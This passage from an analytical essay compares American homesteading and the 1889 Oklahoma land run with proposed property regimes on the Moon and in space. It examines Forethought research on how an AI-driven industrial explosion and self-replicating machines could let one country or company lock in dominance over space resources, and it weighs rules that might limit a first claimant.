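Under the 1862 Act, the government gave away land it claimed to own, much of it taken or bought from Native nations, and a settler's patent depended on that claim. These plans lack that basis because the United States has no such claim to the Moon.

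The bill's drafters acknowledge this. They propose to replace title as a "gift of the sovereign" with title based on "use and occupation", and they deny that recognising such title would be national appropriation. But Article II lists use and occupation as means of appropriation. The drafters' argument therefore works only if Article II does not apply to private owners, which is the weaker reading.

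American recognition would also give limited protection. The bill would impose sanctions on anyone who seizes a recognised claim and bar the sale of seized land to Americans, but it would not provide military defence. These measures might deter a company that needs American customers or banks. They would do less to stop a rival state, and a lender would place a lower value on land that it could not safely repossess and resell.

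Berin Szoka and James Dunstan objected to Simberg's plan because it would invite rival national claims. Congress could recognise one company's title to a crater while China recognised another's, and neither country's courts bind the other. The Space Homestead Act would offer equal rights to citizens of countries that pass similar laws, and would instruct the State Department to seek a treaty. This could work among allies. But if owners cannot settle overlapping claims themselves, the bill has a US court divide the land, and a rival government would have little reason to accept the result.

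Zitelmann (2026), in *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, imagines a rule that would give first arrivals even more. Whoever starts mining an asteroid could claim all of it, and whoever starts building on Mars, even with robots, could claim the surrounding land. He expects "a genuine race" to follow and thinks that would be good because it would attract investors.

A company that owned a whole asteroid would have less reason to strip it in a hurry, but companies would instead race wastefully to get there first. Letting robots establish the claim would also remove the slow and costly part of homesteading, which was living on the land.

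Zitelmann also argues that settlement will begin before the law is ready, as it did in the American West. He quotes the economist Hernando de Soto on squatters who believed that their labour made the land theirs. Many eventually got title, but only after Congress let them buy their plots, most broadly in an 1841 act. They needed approval from a government that claimed the land, and settlers on Mars would have no such government.

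Salter's model avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on giving out land. He revives a lease that Spencer Heath MacCallum drafted in 1996 for an imaginary orbital community called ORBIS. A company would own the community and lease sites to residents permanently. It would promise not to tax them and would cover uninsured losses from theft, fire or injury in public areas. Salter argues that owners would govern well because bad government would lower the value of their property and because unhappy residents could leave.

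This needs no change in the law for a station in orbit, because the company would own the structure under Article VIII. On the Moon, the company could lease out rooms in a base but would not own the ground beneath them. Leaving would be expensive, and Salter accepts that choice between communities will matter less while there are only a few. The arrangement is almost the reverse of homesteading, which made settlers owners instead of tenants.

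### Is the frontier empty?

Supporters of space settlement often say that it avoids the worst part of the American precedent because nobody lives on the Moon. In *Engineering Territory*, Utrata (2023) disputes that this makes the two cases fundamentally different. She argues that colonists did more than mistake inhabited land for empty land. They divided it into plots that someone could own exclusively, which many Indigenous peoples had not done, and in the same process took it from those peoples. Treating the Moon as an empty frontier also turns a place into territory.

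Utrata argues that people could think of the Moon in different ways. Everyone shares it as a source of light. The US law of 2015 treats it as a store of objects that miners can remove and own. A 2022 report from the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, goes further and proposes a homesteading system for "plots of moon land". Who gets a say depends on which view prevails. If the Moon is a commons, people on Earth can help decide what happens there, but they lose much of that say once it becomes private land.

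People on Earth who have no means of reaching the Moon now have a legal right of access to every part of it, so they would have something to lose from lunar homesteading. This weakens the claim that an empty place is free for the first comer to take. Lunar homesteading would still not be as harmful as what happened in Oklahoma, where the government removed people from their homes.

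## Could a lead in AI turn first claims in space into permanent dominance?

Under the US interpretation of space law, whoever mines the Moon or an asteroid owns the material they extract, and no rule limits how much they can take. The lack of a limit matters little while mining machines are rare and expensive. But if machines could build more machines, a country or company that started early might take most of what was within reach before anyone else arrived.

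William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe this danger in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could handle very rapid progress in AI.

### From faster research to factories in space

Their argument begins with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over most research, including research into better AI, so that progress speeds up. In 2025 they estimated that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. At those rates, AI's effort would far exceed the human effort soon after matching it. They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about a 600-fold rise in total research effort. Their conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold rise, which leaves a wide margin for delays from slow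 experiments and scarce equipment.

An industrial explosion could follow, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots can replace human labour in making more machines. Factories have always needed workers, so adding machines alone has never kept output growing quickly for long. If robots could mine the ore, make the parts and build the next factory, that limit would disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months.

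Growth this fast would eventually require more than Earth can supply. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Whoever captured even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. They could dominate other countries without attacking them or making them poorer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Russia as their precedent instead of the American frontier. Russia grew from a regional state in the mid-1500s to an empire by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the increase in territory at fiftyfold, and argue that Russia is still powerful largely because of that land, despite several political upheavals. The example supports their claim that territory can outlast the advantage that won it. It is weaker evidence for dominance, because Russia has about a ninth of the world's land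 but has never dominated the world economy.

The stakes are larger beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that about ten billion galaxies are within reach, and that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. The claim about defense is the least certain part of this argument, because nobody knows what weapons either side would have.

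### Two ways that claims in space could matter

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, describes two cases in which claims in space could affect the balance of power.

In one scenario, each country takes a share of space in proportion to its economy. Suppose better technology has given one country 90% of world output. If everyone stayed on Earth, that country would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, those claims would make its lead permanent without enlarging it, because the others could learn everything it knew and still have only a tenth of the resources.

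In the other case, the race is winner-takes-all, and a country with 60% of world output gets more than 90% of the resources. Davidson finds this plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen. He notes that the country might get only 60%, especially if its rivals foresaw this outcome.

Machines that copy themselves could produce the second case. As an illustration, suppose two rivals start with equal numbers of such machines, but one starts a year earlier. Both sets of machines double at the same rate, and each rival claims resources in proportion to its machines until everything is claimed. If the lead is L and the doubling time is D, the leader's share is:

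share = 2^(L/D) / (1 + 2^(L/D))

| Doubling time | Leader's share with a one-year lead | Leader's share with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 67% | 54% |
| Six months | 80% | 59% |
| Three months | 94% | 67% |
| One month | Over 99.9% | 89% |

If the machines double in number every year, a competitor that starts a year late could draw level by starting with twice as many. With monthly doubling, it would need 4,096 times as many, so it would have no realistic hope of catching up.

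Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the work people do). He later said faster growth was more plausible than he had first thought, and he thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks. Monthly doubling across the solar system is hard to reconcile with journeys that take months, so the bottom row fits growth on a single body, such as the Moon, better than growth across many.

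### How this compares with Oklahoma in 1889

The land run also rewarded people for arriving first, but the government had set limits on what an early arrival could gain.

| | Oklahoma, 1889 | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | Tens of thousands of people with similar means | A few countries and companies with very unequal means |
| Limit on a claim | 160 acres each | No limit on extracted resources |
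| Conditions | Five years of living on the land and farming it | No residence or farming required |
| Resale | Settlers could sell once they had title | Some national laws let miners sell what they extract, but not the ground |
| Enforcement | Land offices, courts and cavalry | No court that automatically hears disputes, and no state above the claimants |

Space therefore lacks the cap, the residence requirement and the enforcing state, and it may also lack the near-equal claimants. Only resale partly applies, and it would help less than on the frontier because an owner who held nearly everything could set the price.

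The residence rule for homesteaders would be hard to copy in space. It slowed them down because each person could live in only one place, but robots could occupy thousands of sites at once.

The biggest difference from homesteading is that a space mine that supplied metal for more mining robots would help its owner take one deposit after another. A farmer who staked a quarter section in the Oklahoma land rush of 22 April 1889 had used up the right to claim land, and growing wheat there did not help the farmer claim more.

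If one claimant had a clear lead in AI, the race for space resources might waste less effort and money than the land runs did (economists call this waste "rent dissipation"), but the winner would end up with far more power.

### Could Earth settle the contest first?

Industry on Earth has plenty of room to grow before it needs to expand into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could increase its energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, which would take more than six years if output doubled yearly. One country might pull far ahead in that time.

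Davidson explains how. Once output can buy more labour, in the form of AI and robots, a larger economy may grow faster as well as being larger. He models this with the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it has 86% of the total, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only until physical limits take over.

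Trade makes such a lead harder to build. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

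The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what a leader has to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit from helping, say, German firms build advanced robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich its own companies. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually determined effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

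These points make it less likely that one country will be far ahead when large-scale work in space begins. They are weaker evidence that a lead in space would fade afterwards. A follower that copies the leader's robots still can't get the material that others have already mined from an asteroid. The table above shows that with monthly doubling, even a three-month delay in copying would leave the leader with an 89% share.

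In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack estimates that the United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much computing power. The extra computing power would let the United States run many more AI workers even if Chinese models were equally good, but it would not by itself supply the factories and robots that an industrial explosion needs.

### Could a leader keep rivals out of space?

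Davidson's analysis sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop a leader. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, consider the use of force by both the leader and other countries.

They first examine "soft lock-out", in which the leader fills the best orbits or claims the best lunar sites without using or threatening force. They estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space, or about 5–7% of a $1 trillion programme. So even if safety zones gave one operator control of the best polar sites, a determined rival could probably afford to go elsewhere.

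"Hard lock-out" means destroying rivals' rockets as they take off, using interceptors stationed in orbit. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford it, and is already planning a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defence. But the estimate assumes that rockets launch from today's fixed sites. A rival could also respond by launching many rockets at once, shooting down the interceptors or threatening war on Earth.

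Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance that hard lock-out gives the leader complete and lasting dominance, an 85% chance of a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still recover from, and a 10% chance that power in space simply reflects power on Earth. These figures are judgements. The 5% covers only dominance through lock-out, and they say there are other plausible routes to dominance through space.

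Parrack and Davidson discuss the American position in Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could use this advantage to "pull up the ladder", and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to lock rivals out but not to use it.

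Part of this capability already exists. Salter (2026) reports in *The tragedy of the orbital commons* that the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said in September 2026 that the country has weapons in orbit. The Space Force described means of disrupting, degrading or destroying an adversary's capabilities. These weapons are far from a system that could stop every launch, but they give rivals a reason to prepare their own before the American lead grows.

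A leader might not need force. The episode also covers advantages that come from starting early, such as more chances to test and improve designs, and material already in space that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. These advantages work much like the one-year lead in the example. A rival could still reach space but would find the leader's industry far ahead.

The leader could also be a company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that SpaceX carries out five of every six US launches. Davidson thinks it possible, but unlikely, for one company to outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company whose $1 trillion of machines doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital owned by everyone else. The company would need a near-monopoly on advanced AI and a government that did not step in.

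### What rules could limit the first claimant?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries should agree on how to divide space before they know who will win. A country that thinks it has a 20% chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because a fifth of the Sun's output is still more than 400 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Once a country knows it has won, it has little reason to share. The American lead in launch and computing power may already be weakening the incentive to make a deal, although China could still pull ahead in industry on Earth. Parrack and Davidson discuss how this could shape a wider bargain between the two countries.

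MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, suggests rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept a limit more easily if they think it will never apply. But the 1% test looks too blunt. The space industry is already about 0.6% of the world economy, mostly because of services such as communications and navigation, so ordinary growth in satellites could trigger the rules. A measure of how much industry operates beyond Earth orbit would fit the concern better.

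MacAskill also proposes limiting the types or quantities of resources that anyone may use, or requiring multilateral approval. A cap is the closest equivalent to the 160-acre rule, and it deals directly with self-replicating machines. It would have to apply to the total held under common control, because a company could otherwise file many claims or create a thousand subsidiaries.

Oklahoma's 1901 land lottery removed the reward for speed, and a lottery for sites in space could do the same. If only countries with rockets could enter, it would divide the sites among the few leaders. If every country could enter and winners could lease out their sites, a country without a space programme could still gain. That would work only if the leader agreed to pay rent to countries that could not evict it.

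Governments could auction sites and share the proceeds among all countries. But the leader in AI would probably be the richest bidder, so without a cap on purchases, an auction could concentrate ownership as much as a race. Sites auctioned now would also sell for very little, since few bidders expect an industrial explosion.

Countries could instead own space industry jointly and divide the income. This would protect those that start late, because their share would not depend on how many machines they have. Countries have run a space project together before, through Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. But Intelsat provided a service its members wanted and did not require the leading power to give up a chance at dominance.

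**Temporary claims.** Intelsat began under interim agreements, and countries started negotiating permanent terms five years later. MacAskill says this helped bring in countries other than the United States. He suggests that new laws on space should likewise expire after perhaps twenty years unless governments renew them. Twenty years could be far too long for claims to resources. If the holder's industry doubled every year, it would grow about a million-fold before the claim expired, and nobody else might then be strong enough to take the site back. A limit based on the amount extracted would be safer.

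### Would a leader keep its promise?

MacAskill compares agreements to limit growth to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the other side then cheats in return. The United States could promise to limit how much new power capacity it builds each year, and China could do the same for as long as the United States kept its promise. Large factories and power stations are hard to hide, which would make cheating easier to detect.

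An agreement works only if cheating once is not enough to win. If a rival's machines doubled in number every year, it would have about a fifth more of them by the time a violation was discovered three months later. If they doubled every month, it would have eight times as many. Fast growth therefore makes an agreement more valuable but harder to enforce.

An alliance has a further reason for restraint. Davidson imagines a hundred equal powers, of which 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so members might prefer a rule against starting the process. He doubts that this risk would restrain a single country or an alliance united by a shared ideology.

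MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make promises binding, for example if two countries verifiably built their automated forces to obey a treaty. Nobody has shown that this would work between rival states. The leader would also have to accept such controls while other countries could still force it to. They would have an opportunity when the leader launches its first machines, because an industry in space depends on launch sites that other countries can watch, sanction or attack until it can supply itself.
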